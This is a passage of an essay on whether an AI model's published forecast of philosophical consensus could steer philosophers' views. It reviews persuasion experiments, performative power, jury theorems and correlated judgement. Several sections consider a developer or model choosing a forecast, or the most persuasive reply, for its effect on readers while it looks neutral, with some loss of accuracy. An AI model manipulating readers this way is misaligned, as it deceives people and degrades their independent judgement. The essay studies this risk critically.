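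The same researchers showed how a developer could make a model more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At every turn, the model holding the conversation wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, and made the smaller one at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. By comparison, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 points, and using information about the participant added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

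In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the top two candidates in an upcoming election in the United States, Canada or Poland. The conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video adverts usually do. However, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

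Philosophers hear arguments from other people throughout their careers, so it matters whether AI models are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after coaching that included practice against the AI, they still trailed it by about 4 points.

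The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Across the human and AI groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims, more so than the number of accurate claims. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner made false claims.

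This advantage may be smaller in philosophy. A debate about whether numbers exist can draw on fewer facts than a debate about machine consciousness, where dozens of facts about brains and computers are relevant. But the 2026 paper suggests that people may treat the number of points as a sign of a strong case. If so, a model could get the same advantage from a long list of philosophical arguments.

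The effects also went beyond survey answers. In another experiment in the 2026 paper, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, three times the effect of professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. These results make it less likely that survey participants only told researchers what they wanted to hear.

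### How long the effect lasts

A survey in 2040 would measure only the influence that remained by then. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect they measured remained after more than a month.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer in their 2026 study, in which 2,782 participants rated their views again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

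A single conversation in 2027 would therefore probably have little direct effect on a philosopher's answer in 2040. The effect would have less time to fade if a developer rewarded forecasts using weekly polls, or if people consulted the model regularly. For example, a philosopher who talked to the model in the week of the 2040 survey would answer before the effect had faded much.

### Advice on moral questions

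Some experiments have used standard philosophical cases instead of political statements. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In one version, a bystander can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

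ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. The researchers showed each participant one of these answers, then asked for their own judgement. In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it. In the bridge version, the advice changed the majority view. Attributing the answer to an unnamed moral adviser instead of ChatGPT made little difference.

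Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 Americans but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. These people had probably read the advice carefully, so the effect on all readers may be smaller. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows how much the effects of the two kinds of advice differed, but not how much either kind changed people's minds.

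Participants were poor judges of how much the advice influenced them. When the researchers asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgements they thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. A developer therefore couldn't measure a forecast's influence just by asking philosophers whether it had changed their minds.

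A later study by Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, had 1,925 participants across two experiments. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions much as an expert's did, but it did not always influence either moral or practical decisions. Decisions based on negative emotions, for example, were harder to change. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow the advice, whether or not they trusted AI.

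The advice in these experiments came with reasons, so we can't tell whether people were persuaded by the reasons or deferred to the AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested an AI's answers without reasons. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. But people have little reason to defend a first impression of some faces, so the rate may be lower for a philosopher who has defended a view in print for 20 years.

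Telling readers that an argument came from an AI does not seem to make them much more resistant to it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views on policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, and labelling the author as an AI instead of a human made no significant difference. Suspicion of bias can matter more than the label. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at persuading people of the consensus view among academic economists when those people perceived it as politically biased. A forecast of philosophical opinion might avoid this suspicion, because it looks like a neutral report even if the model chose it for its effect on readers.

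### Influence through help with writing

A model's output can also change opinions without looking like an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short online post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others used a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favour one side.

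In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.22 standard deviations (d = 0.22). For the critical assistant, the difference was 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction. The researchers measured these effects in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long they lasted.

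People wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, so convenience alone did not explain the result. Few noticed the slant. Even among people whose views probably conflicted with the assistant's, only 30% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments. Philosophers often work out what they think by writing. If a forecasting model also helped them draft papers, it could influence later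 opinion even among people who never read its forecasts.

### Learning what other people think

A consensus forecast can influence people just by telling them what others will believe. The most similar large experiments told the public what scientists agree on. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,527 people on six continents. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a second group also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither.

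Before the experiment, participants underestimated the 97% figure by 12 points on average. Reading it raised their estimates substantially (d = 0.47) but had much less effect on their own beliefs that climate change is real (d = 0.06) and that humans cause it (d = 0.10). The researchers found no clear effect on support for public action. Two earlier meta-analyses, mostly of studies from the United States, found similar results.

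People can therefore learn what others think without adopting the same view. In the bandwagon example, 70 of every 100 philosophers accepted a claim once they expected enough others to accept it. The climate message strongly changed what participants thought scientists believed, but few participants seem to have adopted a view because others held it, as those philosophers did.

The climate message also reported near-unanimity, which is rare in philosophy. Adding the 88% figure to the 97% figure did not make people more likely to believe that climate change is a crisis. Većkalov and colleagues suggest this may be because even a little perceived disagreement among scientists can weaken such a message. A forecast that 60% of philosophers will accept a claim also implies that 40% will not. Reports of weaker agreement can still have an effect. In an experiment described in *Changes in perceived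 scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, researchers told some people that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others that only 63% did. They also tested messages about the safety of genetically modified food, and found that beliefs on both subjects shifted with the perceived consensus.

These messages told lay people what experts think. A philosopher reading a consensus forecast would learn what colleagues think, and could assess the arguments without relying on them. That might weaken the effect, but colleagues also decide who gets published and hired, which gives philosophers a reason to avoid ending up with an unpopular view. Election polls are a closer comparison because they tell voters about other voters. But polls report present opinion, while a forecast of future opinion may suggest to readers that one side has the better arguments and will eventually win. None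 of the experiments described here tested that possibility.

### Performative power

Each experiment tested a particular message on a particular group. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a general measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. They developed it for digital platforms such as video sites, where regulators find it hard to define the market or measure a company's power over prices.

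The measure compares what each person does now with what they would do if the company acted differently:

P = the largest possible average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)) over all participants u

Here z(u) is a person's current behaviour, z_f(u) is what they would do if the company took action f, and dist is the distance between the two. The company's performative power, P, is the largest average distance that any available action would produce. Testing a single action gives a lower bound on P, because another action might have a larger effect.

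For a consensus forecast, the actions are the figures the developer could publish, and the behaviour is whether each philosopher accepts the claim. On the straight line with a baseline of 60% and w = 0.4, a forecast of 60% leads to 60% acceptance, while the alternative with the largest effect, a forecast of 0%, leads to 36%. If everyone who changes their answer moves in the same direction, the forecaster's performative power is the difference between these acceptance rates, 0.24.

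The measure also limits how much steering can improve a score. Hardt and colleagues prove that training on existing data gives an average penalty at most 4L_zP above the lowest possible, where L_z, the penalty's sensitivity to the data, is again 1 for yes-or-no answers. In this example the limit is 0.96, which is almost useless because forecasting 80% instead of 60% gained only 0.008. But when P is close to zero, the theorem implies that steering gains almost nothing.

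Competition reduces performative power. In one of the paper's models, people choose at random among several companies, so each company has a share of the influence that a monopoly would have. Suppose ten equally popular AI models have a combined influence weight of 0.4, or 0.04 each, and nine of them forecast 60%. If the developer of the tenth scores it on individual philosophers' answers, its best forecast is about 60.4%, compared with 80% for a single model that everybody consults.

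This protection fails if the companies act together, because their combined power then equals that of a monopoly. AI models could have a similar combined effect without any agreement between companies, if similar training led them to produce similar forecasts. No single company would gain much by exaggerating, but the profession would still hear the same figure from all ten.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in online search. They wrote a browser extension that sometimes rearranged search results before the user saw them, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it during their normal browsing and made about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

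Moving the top result down one place reduced the share of searches in which people clicked on it from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. The share was 66% lower on pages where the result was in second place below adverts and shopping boxes than on pages where it was first with nothing above it.

Whichever result the extension put first usually received the most clicks. If a search engine ranked results by predicted clicks, its predictions could therefore come true under several different rankings, much like the forecaster's on the bandwagon curve. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result received more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there. Clicking a result is also a much smaller commitment than adopting a philosophical opinion, so the size of this effect is weak evidence about w.

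The experiment's design is more useful than its figures, because a developer could adapt it to measure w. The developer could randomly show some philosophers a forecast of 40% and others a forecast of 60%, then ask for their own views. In the straight-line model, w is the difference in acceptance between the two groups divided by the difference between the forecasts. If acceptance differed by 8 percentage points, w would be 8 / 20 = 0.4.

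Small effects would be hard to detect. If w were 0.04, the two groups would differ by only 0.8 points, and the developer would need about 60,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Philosophers also talk to one another, so the forecast shown to one group could influence the other and make the measured effect too small. The method that Hardt and colleagues propose for digital platforms assumes there is no such spillover.

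### Rough values for the influence weight

The existing experiments did not test consensus forecasts, but they allow a rough estimate of w. On the straight line, w is the change in opinion divided by the gap between the forecast and the baseline. A model that argues for one side can be treated as if it had forecast 100% agreement with that side. With the writing assistant that favoured social media, agreement rose from 35% to 45% and the gap was 65 points (100 − 35), so w is 10 / 65, or about 0.15.

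The other estimates need further assumptions. For the 2026 conversations, the assumptions are that average agreement would otherwise have been 50 out of 100, and that agreement on that scale can be treated as the share of people who accept the claim. For the climate message, they are that people were evenly split before reading it and that their views follow a bell curve. An effect size of d = 0.10 would then raise acceptance from 50% to about 54%.

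| What people saw | When they answered | Rough influence weight |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's verdict on a group of faces | Immediately | 0.33 |
| A conversation with a persuasive AI | Immediately | 0.26 |
| The same conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 0.04 |
| One-sided writing suggestions | In the same session | 0.15 |
| A report that 97% of scientists agree | In the same session | 0.085 |

These weights are for people who saw the message. If only 30% of the profession consulted the model, a weight of 0.26 among its users would become 0.08 for the whole profession. With a 60% baseline and a score based on individual answers, the best forecast would then be about 60.9%, so exaggerating would improve the model's score very little.

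Repeated use could have the opposite effect. Suppose that each conversation permanently closes 4% of the remaining gap between a philosopher's view and the model's. A philosopher who had 20 conversations between 2027 and 2040, fewer than two a year, would move 56% of the way to the model's view. The experiments don't show whether effects add up like this. People might stop responding to arguments they had already heard, or hear equally good arguments from a model on the other side.

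The shape of the reaction curve can't be determined from any of these estimates. Comparing one message with no message gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. If opinion shifts suddenly once a forecast passes 50%, an experiment that tests only 97% will miss it. The shape matters because it determines whether a model could make several different forecasts that would each prove accurate. To find it, researchers would have to show many different forecasts on the same question, each to a different group.

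### From the public to the profession

Philosophers may be harder to influence than the people in these experiments. Many already know the main arguments on both sides and have a reputation tied to one side. The climate message corrected people's estimates of the consensus less if they had heard it before, and a philosopher has probably heard most of a model's arguments. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But even the better-informed participants were members of the public, so this difference may not show how a specialist would react.

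The experiments also gave the AI unusually favourable conditions. It argued for one side without opposition, and researchers paid participants for their attention. A published forecast would attract critics, who would have years to find mistakes in its reasoning. An honest forecast of 60% would also need to include the reasons many philosophers will remain unconvinced, and those reasons might leave some readers unconvinced too.

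Other features of professional life could make the influence larger than short experiments suggest. An experiment that compares people who saw a message with people who did not misses the effect of the first group later persuading others. If every ten philosophers who change their minds persuade five more, and those five have the same proportional effect, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which approaches 20, twice the direct effect. Short experiments also miss the effects of research funding and of later models that learn from the debate.

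Some people who answer the 2040 survey will have begun studying philosophy during the 13 years after the forecast appeared, and may have used AI models from their first essay. Jakesch and colleagues discuss a psychological theory that people without firm opinions infer them partly from their own behaviour, including what they write. If this theory explains the writing assistant's effect, students may be more open to such influence than established philosophers.

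## Does agreement still count as evidence once people consult the same AI?

The proposal to train a model on philosophical consensus depends on the hope that opinion tends to move towards the better-supported view. If most of a thousand philosophers reach the same answer separately, their agreement is a reason to believe it. But if they all consulted the same AI model first, their agreement may add little evidence beyond the model's answer.

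### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet explained why a majority can be more reliable than its members. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If people judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of five and about 98% of the time in a group of 100, with ties settled by a coin toss.

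The theorem applies only if the vote doesn't create the correct answer. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that society could still have constructed the moral facts, as long as it did so before the vote. But if moral truth were whatever philosophers ended up agreeing on, their agreement could not be evidence about it.

Philosophers' judgements weren't independent even before AI, because philosophers read the same books and learn the same thought experiments. Any influence that several people share can correlate their judgements, and a secret ballot doesn't remove this correlation. If the shared evidence is misleading, asking more people who rely on it doesn't help. *Jury Theorems* explains that even an enormous group relying on shared evidence is right only about as often as that evidence supports the right answer.

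### What 100 opinions are worth

The cost of a shared influence can be calculated. Suppose n people make errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent people it would be σ² divided by their number, so the group carries as much information as this many independent people:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

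With 100 philosophers and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 5. Surveying 1,000 philosophers barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same quantity to approximate the probability that a correlated majority is right. For 100 philosophers who are each right 60% of the time, the correlation lowers that probability from 98% to about 67%.

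The loss is even clearer when an outsider tries to learn from a survey. If 100 independent philosophers split 60 to 40, an outsider who started undecided should put the odds that the majority is right at more than 3,000 to 1, because each vote in the margin of 20 multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4. With only five effective votes, the same split is like three against two, and the odds are about 1.5 to 1.

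An AI could add to the correlation by acting as what the jury theorem literature calls an opinion leader. Models with an opinion leader assume that each philosopher copies the leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. Suppose the AI is wrong and a quarter of philosophers copy it. If 60% of the rest are right, only 45% of all philosophers are right (0.75 × 0.6), so the majority is wrong too. Once more than one sixth copy the AI, the majority of a large profession is right only when the AI is right, and adding more philosophers doesn't change this. The rough influence weights in the previous section ranged from 0.04 to 0.33, on both sides of this threshold.

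*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates an opinion leader's influence into standard correlations. In the simplest case, where the AI is exactly as accurate as the philosophers, the correlation between two philosophers is the square of the probability that a philosopher copies the AI. A copying probability of one sixth gives a correlation of only 0.03. Philosophers could therefore look almost independent when researchers compare them in pairs, and still be no more reliable as a group than the AI.

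### Asking several models

A philosopher who consults several AI models instead of one may gain little independent evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

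That probably overstates the dependence. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction, so some correlation would remain even if the models had nothing in common. Similarly, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than they would by chance, even if neither depends on the other. The models in Spiro's study are also several generations old.

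Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how much disagreement to expect from independent advisers. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two of them dissent in about 61% of cases. On harder questions, where each is right only 60% of the time, 19 or more would agree about once in 1,900 questions. Sasahara and colleagues call less disagreement than expected a "dissent deficit". If easy questions and differences in ability can't explain the deficit, it suggests that the advisers' answers are not independent.

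People tend to find such agreement reassuring rather than suspicious. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments with panels of AI advisers in which strong consensus led participants to rely too much on the advice, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecast can also cause people to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a philosopher is 50% confident in a claim, and an AI model then endorses it. The philosopher thinks the model is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, and so becomes 75% confident. A later survey finds that more of the profession now accepts the claim. If the philosopher treats this as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1, or 90%. If a newer model trained on the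 debate also endorses the claim, and the philosopher counts that the same way, the odds become 27:1, or 96%. But if the other philosophers copied the first model, and the newer model was trained on their writing, there was only one piece of evidence, and the philosopher should have stayed at 75%.

People often fail to notice when agreement comes from a shared source. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when its supporters all relied on a single source as when they had independent ones. Language models can make the same mistake. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models sets of reports that stated which ones repeated earlier ones. After eight repetitions, models trained only to give the right probabilities had still shifted their odds by a factor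 of about three on average. Additional training to ignore repetition reduced the shift, measured in log-odds, by about 90%. Those reports labelled the repetition, though, whereas an essay defending a philosophical view seldom mentions that its author first met the argument in a chatbot's answer.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), double counting can lock a group into a false belief. In the paper's mathematical model, described earlier, the quantity (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ measures how much weight a piece of evidence has when it returns to the AI system through its users. At 0.9, the evidence adds 0.9 of its original weight on its first return, 0.81 on its second, and so on, for a total of ten times its proper weight. The group becomes overconfident, but new observations receive the same boost, so it still finds the truth. At 1.1, evidence gains weight on every return, so the earliest observations,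 including their accidental errors, outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues simulated the mathematical model 15 times at each setting, and at 1.1 the group settled on a false value every time.

The result holds only if people never realize that the AI system's opinion includes their own. Anyone who knew where the opinion came from could discount it, although even an expert would struggle to work out by how much. The users in the model also never talk to each other and have only one AI system to consult.

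The researchers' other evidence has different gaps. The language models in their simulation received no new evidence about the topics in 200 rounds, so nothing external could correct them. Their convergence is therefore unsurprising, although it is less obvious that they would end up near an extreme instead of the middle. The WildChat conversations show what users wrote about but not what they believed, so variety could have dropped because people began using a new version for a narrower range of tasks, without changing their minds.

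### Predicting moral change

*ProgressGym*, the collection of historical texts and models introduced earlier, is meant to prevent lock-in by helping AI systems anticipate moral change rather than just reinforce the values of their own time. Besides PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve, it includes an easier task, PG-Follow, in which a system scores well by keeping up with values as they change from century to century.

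On these tasks, Qiu and colleagues trained some systems on the latest century's preferences and others on a forward projection of the trend in those preferences. Projection helped little. On PG-Predict, which was meant to reward foresight, the best system trained only on the latest century scored 31.7, and the best that used projection scored 31.3. On PG-Coevolve, where the AI system's outputs also influence the simulated people, projection scored slightly higher, 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers call these results exploratory.

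If a system can do this well by copying present values, its score is weak evidence that it understands why values change. PG-Coevolve is also flawed as a test of progress, because it rewards an AI system for moving people sooner towards the values they later adopted in history. If those values had been worse, the system would still earn reward for leading people to them early. A developer who rewards forecasts of philosophical consensus likewise assumes that later opinion is better.

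Qiu and colleagues found that the historical stand-ins also had only a limited ability to reflect real trends in values. Each stand-in was a modern Llama 3 model retrained on old text, so it may have kept some twenty-first-century values. Over 99% of the old text was in English.

### Is AI narrowing the range of arguments?

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from what models write. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays people wrote for 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five leading models on the same questions. Of the main arguments people made, 65.3% were unique within their debate. When the researchers took one representative argument from each model, only 3.4% were unique. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility,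 while only two of the nine human writers did.

Asking the models for varied answers helped. A typical model then covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and the five together covered 74%. The five covered nearly all of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. This could matter in philosophy, where a new position often begins with one person. The automatic judges that Kim and colleagues tested, including two trained on human preferences, also tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with rare ones. Using such judges in training could therefore make the narrowing worse.

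Kim and colleagues measured the variety of arguments but not their quality, and some arguments may be rare because they are bad. Other work questions how strong the general tendency toward similar answers is. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that it had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would differ more in any case. They still found some excess similarity with a stricter comparison, but better prompting reliably increased variety, and they left open whether the hivemind is real. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the factual claims in models' answers, across 155 topics, have generally become more varied over time.

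The evidence that people's own views are narrowing is weaker. In a user study reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Those essays show what people were willing to submit, which may differ from what they believed.

Reddit discussions show no comparable change. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) corrects its author's earlier finding that AI had narrowed conservative speech more than progressive speech. The original similarity measure had been picking up comment length. After correcting for length, the reanalysis found no such narrowing in six million comments, and the two camps had stopped converging before ChatGPT appeared. A related paper, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures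 Homogenization* (2026), found no break in the similarity of comments within either camp after ChatGPT's release. Spiro also found no AI influence in human forecasts on Metaculus, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

Models asked the same question tend to give the same arguments, but nobody has shown that this has made the public's beliefs more alike. None of these studies examined professional philosophers.

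### Agreement from learning

People who read the same good argument may come to agree because they have learned something. *Jury Theorems* describes deliberation this way. When members of a group share their sources, they become more alike and less independent, but the group becomes more competent because each member draws on a wider range of evidence.

Consulting the same AI can improve people's individual accuracy enough to outweigh their loss of independence. The 100 philosophers in the earlier example are each right 60% of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.2, so their majority is right about 67% of the time. If discussing the question with an AI model made each of them right 80% of the time but raised the correlation to 0.5, they would count as only two independent philosophers, yet their majority would be right more than 80% of the time. A developer who withheld good arguments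 from them to preserve their independence would make the profession less reliable.

Some evidence suggests that talking to AI models can resemble deliberation. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models about policy proposals or, in a control group, about travel. They compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens had read balanced materials, questioned experts and debated the same proposals. Opinion tended to shift in the same direction after talking to an AI about policy as after deliberating, but the control group showed no such pattern. The policy conversations didn't make people's views more alike. If anything, views spread out slightly, though the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant.

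This is encouraging, but the deliberative polls are only a proxy for good judgement, and the models may have led people to the same views in a different way. The effects were very similar across the six models, which could mean that all six passed on the same sound considerations or that they shared the same biases. Philosophers who consulted different models might therefore be hardly more independent than philosophers who all used one.

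AI can also widen a debate if it is designed to. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 participants, that placed a chatbot in small groups discussing the use of AI in healthcare. The chatbot introduced arguments that the group had missed, which broadened the discussion even when participants knew it was an AI. A forecasting model that published the strongest objections to its predicted consensus might also broaden debate among philosophers.

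### Telling learning from copying

A survey can't show whether philosophers have learned or copied, because both groups give the same answer. Researchers would have to look at how opinions changed, and experiments could help.

Researchers could test whether people are learning from AI by having equally capable models argue for opposite sides. If people are learning, the better-supported side should gain more. If both sides gain equally, the models are persuading people without helping them find the truth. The trolley experiments in the previous section are some cause for concern, since readers moved towards whichever ChatGPT answer they were shown.

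Researchers could also separate the forecast from its reasons by showing some philosophers only the predicted percentage, others only the arguments, and others both. If the percentage alone moved opinion as much as the percentage and arguments together, deference would be the likelier explanation. A follow-up could then reveal that one of the arguments rested on a false premise. Philosophers who had understood that argument should change their minds to the extent that the premise mattered, while those who had deferred would probably wait to see whether the forecast changed.

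The variety of reasons philosophers give is a less certain sign. If they converge on a conclusion but keep defending it in different ways, and can answer objections the model never raised, they have probably done some thinking of their own. But convergence on a single argument doesn't prove copying, because a decisive proof would also bring everyone to the same argument.

Spiro's study of Metaculus suggests a more direct test. It took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, and measured how far the human forecasts moved towards the eventual outcome and how far they moved towards the models' forecasts. The human forecasts moved towards the models', but their movement towards the outcome explained this. The test requires a known outcome, which philosophy lacks. Researchers could still apply it to questions that philosophers can settle, such as whether an argument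 is valid or whether Kant made a particular claim. If philosophers adopted the model's mistakes on those questions, their agreement with it on unsettled ones would be weak evidence. If they caught its mistakes, the result would be harder to interpret, because mistakes are easier to catch when the answer can be checked.

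## When is it legitimate for an AI forecast to influence philosophical opinion?

Experiments might show whether philosophers learned from a forecast or copied it, but they could not show that copying was wrong. People routinely accept weather forecasts without assessing the reasons for them, and most would be foolish to ignore those forecasts. If an AI model could reliably predict where careful inquiry leads, ignoring its predictions might also be foolish.

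### The forecast as evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, compares other people's judgements to litmus paper. When litmus paper turns red, that is evidence of acid because the paper reliably turns red in acid. A good forecaster's expectation of rain is evidence of rain because the forecaster is also reliable. On this account, a reader needs to know how often such judgements are right, but not how the forecaster reached them.

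Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes what complete trust would involve. A reader who treats an advisor as an expert follows this rule:

P(H | the advisor has probabilities P′) = P′(H)

Here H is any claim and P is the reader's own probability. If the forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so does the reader. The rule changes if the reader knows something that the forecaster doesn't. In Elga's example, a person who has been secretly seeding the clouds should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding. This probability is P′(H | X), where X is the extra information.

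A reader who relies on a consensus forecast has to trust the model about what future philosophers will accept, and trust those philosophers, who may be wrong, about the claim itself. The second kind of trust resembles the Reflection Principle, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. Elga accepts that the principle fails when the future self will be thinking badly. In an example he takes from David Christensen, Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive, which gives him no reason to believe now that he can. Similarly, if a reader learns in 2027 that philosophers will accept a claim in 2040 only because a model steered them towards it, the forecast is accurate but gives the reader no evidence for the claim.

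The more a reader suspects that a model chose its forecast to steer opinion, the less the forecast should count as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest model has a 70% chance of predicting majority acceptance of a claim if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim should become 70% confident on seeing that prediction. But if the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the model chose the forecast for its effect, and that such a model would predict acceptance half the time whether or not the claim was true, the reader should become only 60% confident. A reader who is certain of the steering should stay at 50%.

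### Readers who already have a view

Many philosophers who read the forecast will already have thought about the question. For them, a prediction that most of their colleagues will disagree with them is higher-order evidence, or evidence about how reliable their own thinking is. *Higher Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) gives the examples of learning that one is tired, that one has taken a drug, or that other competent and well-informed people disagree.

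Elga argues that people should give the judgement of an equal the same weight as their own. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, and you disagree about who won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own verdict each time this happened, a long series of disagreements would convince you that you were the better judge, even though you had never checked a result. Elga calls that absurd, but he admits that equal weight has an unwelcome consequence. Someone with 99 equals would have to give their own careful reasoning a hundredth of the weight, and might as well form opinions by sending out a poll. If a forecast of the consensus were available, they could use that instead of the poll.

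Kelly replies that the original reasons still count. He imagines a mathematician with a valid proof that her colleagues, one after another, independently examine and reject. She should become less confident, because she could have made a mistake. But a valid proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's rejection doesn't cancel it. As more colleagues independently reject the proof, their combined opinion can come to outweigh it almost completely.

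Kelly and Elga would agree about the specialist in medieval logic who has never considered machine consciousness. Kelly accepts that if other people's opinions are all the evidence someone has, those opinions determine what it is reasonable for that person to believe. They would disagree about a philosopher with a sound objection to machine consciousness. Kelly would let the philosopher resist the forecast to some extent because the objection is sound. Elga would ask how likely the philosopher thought it was, before working through the question, that the profession would be right in such a disagreement.

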